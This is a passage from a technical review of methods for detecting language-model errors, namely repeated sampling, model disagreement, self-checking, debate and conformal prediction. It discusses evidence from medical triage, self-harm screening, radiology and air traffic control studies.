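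A second model can expose a repeated error only if it does not make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Other research seems to contradict this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced matches 33% and 13% of the time. On the Colombian law questions described earlier, the figure was 87%.

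These percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided by all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* divided by only the questions that both models got wrong, and it did not require either model to repeat its answer. Suppose model A repeats a wrong answer on 100 questions. Model B gets 30 of them wrong, gives A's answer on 15 of those 30, and gives it in every sample on 10 of those 15. For the same answers, the overlap is 10% by the first method (10 of 100) and 50% by the second (15 of 30).

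The format of the questions also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, while a trivia question has many. But models can repeat each other's errors on open-ended questions too, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found with competition mathematics. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the nonexistent modules that models tried to use in code appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% for other kinds of invented code. Models may converge on a false module name because the same information is missing from their training data.

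*HalluScore* (2026) used another measure, the overlap between the sets of questions on which two models made factual errors, whether or not their wrong answers matched. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models and often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. These figures overstate how often a second model would miss an error, because when two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement still reveals a problem.

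Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. However, most of the questions that every model failed had a sound answer key.

The findings are therefore compatible. The 9.6% describes one pair of older models on short factual questions and is not a general rate at which a second model misses errors. The multiple-choice results are probably a better guide for a triage system that chooses among four levels of urgency. An operator can't judge from the developers' names how much two models' errors overlap, and would have to measure it on cases with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer,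 with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Changing how the model reaches its answer

A system with only one model can have that model solve the problem in different ways. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had a model reason in ordinary language and write a program that calculates the answer. If the two answers match, the system stops. Otherwise, it keeps alternating between the two methods until an answer from one matches an answer from the other, or an ordinary majority emerges.

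Written reasoning and programs tend to fail differently. On a problem about bus times, the reasoning might contain a subtraction error, while the program might divide where it should take the remainder. These mistakes are unlikely to produce the same number.

Across five models and five sets of mathematical and financial problems, the first two answers matched 78.6% of the time. Stopping at the first match between reasoning and code took 4.3 samples on average and gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a vote over 40 written solutions. Stopping when two written solutions matched was less accurate. With a small Llama model, however, stopping at the first match between reasoning and code gave 49.8% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the full vote.

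Saparkhan and colleagues also report that 99.1% to 99.9% of matches were "safe", meaning that the answer was correct or that the full set of samples would also have given a wrong answer. This rate can be higher than the accuracy. Out of 100 matches, 90 could be right, nine wrong where the full set would also be wrong, and one wrong where the full set would be right. The safety rate would then be 99% and the accuracy 90%.

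When reasoning and code agreed on a wrong answer, the model had usually misread the problem in the same way for both. In some cases, it treated a recurring salary increase as a single one, or the year a company broke even as its first profitable year. Running the code correctly does not fix such a mistake. In triage, where the hard part is judging symptoms, a program would probably repeat the judgment the model had already made in words.

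Another method tests whether a model reaches the same answer when it redoes the end of its reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first 75% of each chain of reasoning, had the model write the rest again, and compared the new answer with the original. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, right answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, wrong answers reappeared much more often, 62% of the time, compared with 96% for right ones.

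The researchers used these results to weight votes. In one version, an answer that reappears counts as a full vote and one that appears only once counts as an eighth of a vote. With two possible answers and enough samples, the weighted vote finds the right answer if the model gives it with a probability above r_W/(r_C + r_W), where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. At the rates for the science problems, this threshold is about 25%, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50%. If the model recommends the emergency department only once in 16 attempts, as in the asthma case, the weighted vote would still return the wrong advice.

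Across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, the AUROC of this signal ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, and it beat the other signals in 15 of 20 combinations. The weighted vote typically needed less than a quarter of the tokens to come close to the best accuracy of a plain vote. But Iwase and colleagues calculated the AUROC only on problems where the model had produced at least one right and one wrong answer, so the test excluded unanimous errors. Redoing the end of the reasoning could expose some of these errors by producing a new answer, but not if the mistake is in the 75% of the reasoning that the method keeps.

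### From AUROC to missed errors

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but an operator needs to know how many errors will get through at a particular threshold. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.85, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of the right answers catches about 43% of the wrong ones. If 500 out of 10,000 answers are wrong, the detector catches about 215 errors, misses about 285 and raises 475 false alarms.

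Only 31% of the flagged answers in this example are wrong. With the same detector and threshold, that figure would be 90% on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and 8% if only 1% of the answers were wrong. Reviewers may start to dismiss alarms if they find that most are false. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that thresholds chosen on a balanced set of questions do not carry over directly to real use, where the proportions differ.

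Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many errors they help a reviewer find. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and time to review 50. One detector ranks 25 of the wrong answers as most suspect but cannot distinguish the other 25 from right answers. Another correctly clears half of the right answers but cannot distinguish the remaining right answers from the wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the clinic reviewed the 50 most suspect answers, it would find about 26 errors with the first detector and about five with the second.

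A large gain in AUROC can therefore bring a small gain in accuracy. On HotpotQA, using several models raised the AUROC by 0.15. When Hamidieh and colleagues withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy was 69.2% with several models and 66.2% with the single-model method. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using several models lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%, although the average AUROC had improved.

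*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. The model's stated confidence averaged almost 99% and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Features that a user could see, such as length, wording and readability, barely distinguished them either, with a combined AUROC of 0.55. When the researchers withheld answers on which repeated samples disagreed, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%. This removed most of the errors, but about one in six of the remaining answers was still wrong.

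## Studies on medical and other safety-critical tasks

Researchers tested most of the detectors above on trivia, science and mathematics, where every wrong answer counts the same. Studies in medicine and air traffic control also measured how much harm an error could do. They found that repeated sampling did little to reduce harmful errors, and that models often made the same harmful error across samples. All of these studies measured how often systems erred on recorded or invented cases. No patient or air traffic controller acted on the answers, so the results don't show how often the errors would hurt someone.

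### Disagreement as a warning sign

*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using ten sampled answers: putting them to a vote and treating disagreement among them as a warning. The preregistered study tested seven models with downloadable weights on five medical datasets. Voting changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Disagreement, measured as the entropy of the ten answers, was more useful on some tasks than on others.

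| Dataset | Task | AUROC of disagreement | Accuracy gain from withholding the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Answer questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Answer biomedical questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question from a paper's abstract | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Predict where an emergency patient went next | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

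All four gains were larger than those from withholding answers at random. But someone else has to answer the withheld half, and on the emergency task the remaining answers improve by only about four points.

The study also compared 12 ways of prompting the models, from asking for a direct answer to asking for several rounds of verification. Of 176 comparisons with a baseline, 52 showed a significant improvement and 54 a significant decline. Prompts with several rounds of verification lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, so asking these models to check their work was not a reliable way to prevent errors.

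### Why emergency decisions are harder to check

On LongHealth, samples agreed at a rate of 0.94 when the answer was right and 0.77 when it was wrong, so disagreement was a fair sign of error. On emergency-department disposition (the decision to admit a patient, send them home or transfer them), the rates were 0.83 and 0.79, so the models repeated wrong answers almost as consistently as right ones.

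Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement detects arbitrary errors and misses reproducible ones. Differences between the two tasks could explain why disposition errors are more reproducible. The answer to a LongHealth question is somewhere in the patient's record, and a model that fails to find it has to guess, so its answers vary. An emergency record may not contain the answer, because the disposition decision also depends on how the patient looked, who could help at home and how cautious the physician was. A model that applies the same rule of thumb to the same incomplete record will usually reach the same answer.

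There are also fewer answers to choose from. If a model guesses at random between admission and discharge, its most common answer will still make up 62% of ten samples on average.

Some of these errors may be reasonable decisions, because the benchmark compares each answer with what the hospital did, and another physician might have decided differently. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) argues that the right choice in triage depends on how much worse one considers a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of needing emergency care. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a clinician should refer anyone whose chance is above 5%, including this patient. If it is only four times as bad, the cutoff is 20% and the patient can wait.

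A model makes this trade-off even when nobody has specified it. If it gives too little weight to missed emergencies, it can recommend waiting in every sample. The samples would then agree because they all reflect the same trade-off, which may be wrong for the clinic using the model.

Models may also repeat errors because they rely too heavily on the start of a conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in conversations between nurses and patients. Evidence that came after the chief complaint, the main problem the patient reports at the start, did not improve the models' triage. The study did not examine repeated sampling, but every new sample would begin from the same complaint and could neglect the same later evidence.

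Systems that differ in accuracy can also be almost equally consistent. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran several triage systems ten times on each of 50 scenarios. One system carried out a clinical guideline step by step, while another gave the model the same guideline to read as a whole. Their consistency scores were 0.974 and 0.970. The first was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios, and the second in 43. The second was wrong on all ten runs in one scenario, and the first in none.

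Unanimous errors can be common when the model is small. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a medical question-answering system that drew eight samples per question, mainly from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, all eight samples agreed at once on 59% of the questions, and 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. For GPT-5 on law school admission questions, at most about 1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Because the error rate varies so much, a hospital would need to measure it for its own model and cases.

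### Screening text for self-harm risk

Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a stopping rule in a system that screens text for signs of suicide or self-harm. Up to three reviewers, all Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, read each text in turn. The first does frontline screening, the second reviews risk, and the third checks compliance with the institution's rules. The process ends when a reviewer labels the text "safe" or "unsafe". A reviewer can instead choose "escalate", which sends the text to the next reviewer, or to a clinician if all three escalate.

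An earlier system, in Joshi and Rudow's *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (2026), took a majority vote over a fixed number of samples at each stage. Karnam and Joshi's reviewers instead keep sampling until one label is clearly ahead:

1. All three labels start as candidates.
2. In each round, the system calls the model once for each remaining candidate and updates the share of that candidate's calls that returned its label.
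3. It calculates a margin of error for each share, √(ln(12m²/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of calls made for that label and δ is the permitted error.
4. It drops a label when the highest plausible value of its share is below the lowest plausible value of the leader's.
5. It returns the last remaining label, or escalates if it reaches its limit on calls first.

At a 5% error level, no label can win until each of the three labels has had 24 calls, or 72 in total, even if the model returns the same label every time. When the researchers limited each reviewer to 10 or 50 calls, the system escalated every text. Each call shows which label the model chose, so it could count toward all three labels, which would reduce the minimum from 72 calls to 24.

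The researchers tested the system on 161 chatbot responses from AEGIS 2.0, a content-safety dataset, and 250 Reddit posts about mental health. A false positive is a safe text labeled unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe text labeled safe. The rates below exclude escalated texts.

| Method | False positives, AEGIS | False negatives, AEGIS | False positives, Reddit | False negatives, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
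| One call, one reviewer | 15.9% | 28.3% | 23.7% | 10.0% |
| One call per reviewer | 11.4% | 29.0% | 23.7% | 10.0% |
| Five votes per reviewer | 15.9% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 10.0% |
| Adaptive, up to 100 calls per reviewer | 9.5% | 28.3% | 22.7% | 10.0% |

The 40% reduction in the false positive rate on AEGIS that Karnam and Joshi emphasize, from 0.159 to 0.095, comes from very few texts. The paper reports 163 examples in the dataset, but also 172 safe and 119 unsafe ones, which add up to 291. If the total and the unsafe count are right, 44 examples are safe, which also fits the reported error rates and their margins of error. False positives therefore fell from 7 of 44 to 4 of 42, and the system escalated the other two safe texts instead of labeling them.

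A difference of three texts could easily be due to chance. The version with one call per reviewer had 5 false positives among 44 safe texts and used at most three calls per text, while the adaptive version averaged more than 80 calls.

False negatives, the more dangerous errors, hardly changed. Every method missed the same five of the 50 Reddit posts labeled unsafe. Karnam and Joshi attribute most of the remaining false negatives to faulty labels. They had labeled a Reddit post unsafe if it came from the SuicideWatch forum. One of the five missed posts was from a caregiver asking how to help someone else, and two explicitly denied suicidal intent. The other two expressed distress indirectly. A clinician might recognize this as a warning sign, but the prompt's criteria did not cover it, so further sampling with the same prompt is unlikely to catch these two posts.

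### What counts as a wrong label

The paper states that its algorithm "never confidently commits to a wrong label". More precisely, it proves that each reviewer will, with high probability, either escalate or return the right label. But it defines the right label as the reviewer's most frequent answer, so this is the same kind of guarantee that PPR-1v1 and CITE give.

Suppose a post hints at a plan for suicide, and the model calls it safe 95% of the time and unsafe 5% of the time. At a 5% error level, the system would typically label the post safe after about 90 calls, of which four or five returned "unsafe". This would count as a correct result under the guarantee. The rule also requires as much evidence for "safe" as for "unsafe", although missing a suicide risk is much worse than an unnecessary review. A hospital could instead escalate any text that receives a few "unsafe" votes, but clinicians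 would have more texts to review.

With a limit of 75 calls and a 5% error level, a label can win only if practically every call agrees. The system still labeled 154 of the 161 AEGIS texts, and 38 of its labels (25%) disagreed with the dataset, which suggests that the model repeated its errors steadily. In 34 of those cases, the system labeled a text safe that the dataset labels unsafe. Some of these 34 are mistakes in the dataset, but the near-unanimous votes don't show which ones.

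Karnam and Joshi also claim that errors grow only logarithmically with the number of cases, so a hospital's errors would not increase in proportion to its number of patients. However, this result is relative to a system that always picks the modal label. A model that steadily misses 10% of dangerous posts will still miss twice as many when their number doubles.

### Voting and written evidence in radiology

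Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested whether voting makes harmful errors rarer. They gave 34 open models 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Before the tests, a radiologist labeled an option high-risk if choosing it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, unsafe, covered options that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation.

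The study defines dangerous overconfidence as wrongly choosing a high-risk or unsafe option with a confidence of at least 0.80. Confidence measures agreement among repeated samples and equals 1 − H/ln(k + 1), where H is the entropy of the sampled answers, k is the number of options, and the added 1 accounts for invalid responses. On a four-option question with 20 samples, confidence is 0.88 if 19 answers match and one differs. It is just under 0.80 if 18 match and the other two both choose a second option. On such a question, the model is therefore dangerously overconfident only if it chooses the same high-risk or unsafe wrong answer at least 19 times out of 20.

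In a separate experiment with eight of the models, the researchers compared a single answer with a majority vote, usually over 20 samples.

| Information given to the model | High-risk errors, single answer | High-risk errors, majority vote | Dangerous overconfidence, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Question and retrieved passages | 7.4% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Question and a radiologist's explanation with one distracting sentence | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

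Voting reduced high-risk errors by at most half a percentage point, while the explanation reduced them by 6.6 points. Between 70% and 79% of the high-risk errors that remained after voting met the definition of dangerous overconfidence. A rule that stops after four matching samples would usually have accepted them.

Across all 34 models, adding the radiologist's explanation without the distracting sentence raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. With the explanation, 2.6% of answers were high-risk errors, compared with 12.0% without it, and the rate of dangerous overconfidence was 1.6% instead of 8.0%. But the radiologist wrote each explanation knowing the correct answer, to explain why it was right. Wind and colleagues therefore treat this result as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. A hospital could not supply such an explanation for an unsolved case.

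Automatic retrieval from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, helped much less. Adding one set of retrieved passages raised accuracy to 76.0% and lowered high-risk errors to 9.6%. A more elaborate system, which searched in several steps and wrote a report on the evidence, raised accuracy to 78.1%. However, its rate of dangerous overconfidence, which checking for agreement cannot detect, was 8.0%, the same as with no evidence and higher than the simpler system's 5.7%.

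Combining models did not solve the problem either, since the four groups tested were on average no safer than their best individual member. One group of three large models, voting with the help of retrieved passages, got 13% of the questions wrong. All three models chose the same wrong option on 9% of the questions, which accounts for more than two thirds of the group's errors.

The harmful errors were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk wrong answer when given no added evidence. On one of these, every model was wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. A hospital could look for such cases in its own records and test each new system on them. It would learn more from those tests than from a small change in average accuracy.

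The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on one radiologist's judgment of what is dangerous. A second radiologist, who labeled the options independently, agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The comparison between voting and evidence is more reliable because the researchers applied the same labels to both, but it could also change with different labels.

### Models that check their own answers

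Some systems have a model review its own output before anyone sees it. A triage assistant, for example, might write its advice and then check that it includes the necessary warnings. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models' output was consistent with their own later evaluation of it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the new question. In another, it lists examples of a concept and then judges whether they are valid. This generator–evaluator consistency differs from agreement among repeated samples because the model performs two different tasks.

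The researchers then compared these scores with the models' tendency to repeat known clinical mistakes. After controlling for each model's accuracy on MedQA, which averaged 90%, they found that more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient in their statistical model was 1.12, so a model whose consistency score was 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. A mistake rate of 60%, for example, would rise to about 65%.

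The association appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept. When the analysis controlled for which model gave the answer, the coefficient fell to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. Although the analysis had 440 combinations of model and concept, the evidence comes mainly from differences among ten models, which also differ in age, size and training.

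One of the 12 consistency tests accounted for much of the association. It measured whether a model would write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. This resembles a common triage error, in which a model gives broadly sensible advice but leaves out the symptoms that should send the patient to a hospital. A model that tends to approve whatever it is shown could score well on this test and also approve its own incomplete advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

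How the clinical mistakes were selected also limits the result. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had language models play patients and doctors, used another model to identify the doctors' mistakes, and turned each mistake into a short question. They kept a question only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. If both avoided it, a model could rewrite the question to make the mistake more likely. Medical experts later confirmed 211 of the mistakes.

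GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the ten models in the consistency study, so the selection inflated the error rate of at least one of them on every question. The results therefore don't show that making a model more consistent makes it more dangerous, though they do show that a hospital choosing between two models should not assume the one that approves its own work more often is safer.

### Equal scores and unequal harm in air traffic control

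Two systems can also make about the same number of errors but differ in how dangerous those errors are. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested this in air traffic control, where a pilot repeats each instruction back to the controller so that either can catch a mistake. If the controller says to climb to 25,000 feet and the pilot repeats 35,000, the controller needs to notice immediately, but a filler word in an otherwise correct reply does no harm.

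The first task was to extract the action and its details from 500 real instructions. Conventional scores give partial credit, so a model can get the altitude wrong and still score well. The researchers instead combined the details with a weighted geometric mean, with weights based on ratings from 40 controllers in three countries. For example, an instruction might contain a callsign and an altitude, each with a weight of 1, and a condition such as "after passing RIVER" with a weight of 0.5. If the model gets only the altitude wrong, an ordinary weighted average is 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. The geometric score is 0.01, because one critical error brings the whole score close to zero.

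This score correlated more closely with controllers' judgments of acceptability than a standard measure of accuracy did (0.68 compared with 0.44). But even this stricter score did not show an important difference between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus, which scored 0.338 and 0.343 on extraction. In the second task, each model judged whether 1,000 readbacks, 700 of which contained errors, were correct and how serious any errors were. Both models were about equally good at telling correct readbacks from incorrect ones.

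| Model and prompt | Correct or incorrect readback identified | Readbacks rated less serious than they were |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, basic prompt | 79.4% | 45.9% |
| Qwen-Plus, basic prompt | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with rules and examples | 80.2% | 4.9% |

The last column gives what Chang and colleagues call the dangerous downgrade rate. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini underrated 459 of the 700 incorrect readbacks. It was wrong about whether a readback was correct in at most 206 cases, so in at least 253 of the 459 it detected the error but rated it as less serious than it was. A system that alerts controllers only to serious errors could therefore fail to report errors that the model had detected.

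Adding rules and examples to the prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's downgrade rate to about a ninth of its earlier level but raised its accuracy at identifying incorrect readbacks by less than one point. An operator who looked only at that accuracy would have concluded that the new prompt made almost no difference.

A model can achieve a low downgrade rate by rating everything as serious, so the rate is not enough by itself. Llama-3.1-8B underrated 3.1% of the readbacks but assigned the right level of seriousness to only 24.4%. After further training on examples weighted by risk, it assigned the right level to 93.6%, but its downgrade rate rose to 8.0%. As in emergency triage, which version is better depends on how many false alarms controllers can handle and how much harm each missed error could cause.

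The researchers created the readbacks by altering real instructions. They made 100 examples of each of ten types, so errors were deliberately common, and the rates therefore don't predict how often a model would miss an error in live traffic. Each model gave only one answer per readback, at temperature zero, so the experiment does not show whether repeated samples would have disagreed about the errors that the model underrated.

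## Tests of systems that refer doubtful cases to a person

The self-harm screening system described above referred a text to a clinician only when no label was clearly ahead, so it seldom referred errors that the model repeated. Other systems use past cases with known answers to decide when to refer a case. One flagged about four fifths of the errors on which three models agreed, but also nearly a third of their correct answers. It missed most of the errors in mathematics, where the models were most accurate.

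### How conformal prediction decides when to act

Conformal prediction turns a system's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside labeled cases for calibration.

Suppose a hospital has 19 past cases for which clinicians have established the right level of urgency, and the triage assistant assigns a probability to each of four levels.

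1. For each past case, the hospital calculates a score, which is one minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right level. A probability of 95% gives a score of 0.05, and a probability of 8% gives 0.92.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the permitted rate of misses. With 19 cases and α at 10%, this is the 18th score. Suppose it is 0.70.
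3. For a new patient, the answer set contains every level with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.
4. If the set holds exactly one level, the assistant sends that advice. Otherwise, the case goes to a clinician.

If the assistant assigns 60% to a visit within two days and 35% to the emergency department, the set contains both levels and a clinician decides. If it assigns the four levels 28%, 27%, 25% and 20%, the set is empty and a clinician also decides. If it assigns 94% to the visit, as it might for the asthma patient, the set contains only the visit and the assistant sends the unsafe advice.

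If the new patient resembles the earlier ones, the new case's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 positions in the combined order. It is therefore among the lowest 18 scores 90% of the time, and the set then includes the right level. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the assistant is, because a less accurate assistant gets a looser threshold and larger sets.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. A hospital that calibrates the system on adults and then uses it on children does not meet this condition. Mouzouni points out that updating the model can also violate it, so the hospital would have to recalibrate after each update.

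The guarantee also holds only on average and only for the sets, so it does not show how often the automatic answers are right. Suppose the assistant advises 400 of 1,000 patients and refers the other 600 with sets that contain all four levels. Those 600 sets always include the right level, so all 100 misses that a 90% guarantee allows could fall among the 400 automatic answers, making a quarter of them wrong.

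### Flagging wrong consensus in a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied conformal prediction to a debate among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The questions came from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro and had up to ten options each. In the first round, each model answered alone and gave a probability for every option. In each of three later rounds, it read a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities and answered again. The researchers averaged the three models' probabilities, used half of the questions to calibrate a threshold for each subject and round, and tested the method on the other 4,158. The method produces a set of possible answers for each question, and the target was for 95% of these sets to contain the right one.

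Debate made the majority answer more accurate in every subject. In engineering, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%. But debate also led the models to agree on wrong answers. Of the 1,963 questions on which they disagreed at first, 469 (23.9%) ended with a unanimous wrong answer. On another 117 questions, the models agreed from the start and finished with the same wrong answer. These 586 wrong answers made up about 15% of all unanimous results, and a system that acted on every unanimous answer would have returned all of them.

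The set can contain several answers even when the vote is unanimous, because the vote counts only each model's first choice while the set depends on all the probabilities. If the models give the leading answer 80%, 85% and 90%, the other options share an average of 15%. In engineering, an option needed only 0.5% to enter the final set, so some of these options would be included.

In the last round, the set held more than one answer, which flagged the case, in 480 of the 586 cases of wrong consensus (81.9%) and about 1,100 of the 3,434 cases of correct consensus (31.9%). So about 70% of the flagged unanimous answers were right, and about 4% of the unflagged ones were wrong.

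| Subject | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 9% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 11% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Health | 17% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 32% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 15% | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The method separated right answers from wrong ones best in physics and chemistry. In law, it flagged nearly everything, and the average set held 6.9 options, so a reviewer would have learned little from it. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 errors.

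The 95% target explains the result in mathematics because it allows the sets to miss the right answer 5% of the time. The majority answer was wrong only about 6% of the time, so nearly all the errors fit within that allowance. An option needed 26% to enter the set, which a runner-up rarely had after the models agreed. Likewise, if a triage assistant is wrong on only 4% of patients and the hospital sets a 95% target, the assistant could flag none of those errors and still meet the guarantee.

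A stricter target can leave too many options to be a simple solution. When Wang and colleagues raised the target to 99%, the average final set held about four options in mathematics and nine in law. Debate made the sets larger in most subjects because the models became more confident in their remaining errors and gave the right answers almost no probability. To include those answers, the threshold had to admit nearly every option.

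### Simpler thresholds and early stopping

A much simpler rule, which needs no labeled cases, did nearly as well. It refers a case whenever the leading answer's average probability is below 95%. At the last round, it flagged 79.4% of wrong consensus and 26.8% of correct consensus. Two thresholds tuned on the labeled questions, one for the leading probability and one for entropy, flagged about 80% of wrong consensus and 34% to 35% of correct consensus. In mathematics, the fixed 95% threshold flagged 21 of the 35 errors and about 40 right answers, while the conformal sets flagged four of each.

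Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler rules catch about as many errors. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the reviewer. The list can be useful when it is short, as in physics, where it held 1.3 options on average.

Wang and colleagues also tried ending each debate at the first round in which the set held a single answer. In law, only 6.2% of questions ever reached a single answer, and the rest went to a person. The policy settled about 30 law questions before the last round and got 90.0% of them right, compared with 67.9% for debates that stopped at agreement. The researchers attribute this gain to selecting fewer questions to answer, not to better reasoning. In mathematics, 98.2% of questions reached a single answer, and accuracy was slightly lower than when debates stopped at agreement.

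The guarantee does not cover this policy, because it holds separately for each round that the operator chooses in advance. Checking after every round can break it, as with the Beta rule. The 81.9% is also not the share of errors that the policy would have prevented, because some of those 480 questions may have had a set with a single wrong answer in an earlier round, and the system would already have acted on it.

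The results varied with the models and questions used. When Amazon Nova Pro replaced Qwen-3, the sets flagged 77.4% of cases in five subjects where the models agreed on a wrong answer, but in physics the sets contained the right answer only 90.5% to 92.6% of the time. On LogiQA, a logic test with four options per question, the original models' sets flagged 90.8% of cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, but also 74.2% of cases where they agreed on the right one.

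### How debate spreads a shared mistake

Models in a debate often change their answers to match the majority, whether or not it is right. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu found that groups that began mostly right on TruthfulQA questions reached the right consensus at least 71% of the time. Groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time, and increasing the group size from six to 24 models did not help. Models also abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when their peers were divided.

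Hu argues that a system cannot solve this by reviewing the changes afterward. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so recognizing a harmful change is as hard as recognizing a right answer. Hu proposes giving the models new information, such as retrieved evidence, before they revise. Hu's basic test gave models only their peers' votes and sometimes the peers' confidence. Models may be less likely to follow the majority when they exchange reasons, as they did in Wang and colleagues' debates.

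Groups of models also agree more readily than groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave DeepSeek models the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. Among the 45 groups in which every person spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the model groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. On a reworded version of the puzzle, 74% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement stayed just as high when Shao turned off early stopping, so the stopping rule did not cause it.

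### Calibrating the rank of sampled answers

Conformal prediction can also use repeated samples from one model, without any stated probabilities. Mouzouni, whose certified stopping rule needs at least 53 samples, always draws ten here and ranks the different answers by how often they appear. For each labeled case, the method records the rank of the highest-ranked acceptable answer. If the most frequent answer is wrong and the second most frequent is acceptable, the rank is 2.

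The reliability level is the number of labeled cases with a rank of 1, meaning the model's most frequent answer was right, divided by the number of labeled cases plus one. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right on 474 of 500 labeled problems, for a reliability level of 474/501, or 94.6%. Across five models and five benchmarks, the levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. The highest figure is doubtful because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers on that benchmark without reference answers.

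The reliability level is essentially the accuracy of the vote on labeled cases, so it is a better figure for the triage assistant to report than the 97% from its stopping rule. But it is an estimate and can be too high by chance. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the corresponding lower bound at 95% confidence is 92.9%.

The method gives much less information about individual cases. To build an answer set, it takes the top M entries in the ranking, with M just large enough to reach the target rate on the labeled cases. Sometimes none of the samples is acceptable, so the last entry in the ranking is a warning that the right answer may not be among those sampled. The set counts as successful if it contains an acceptable answer, or if it contains the warning and no sample was acceptable.

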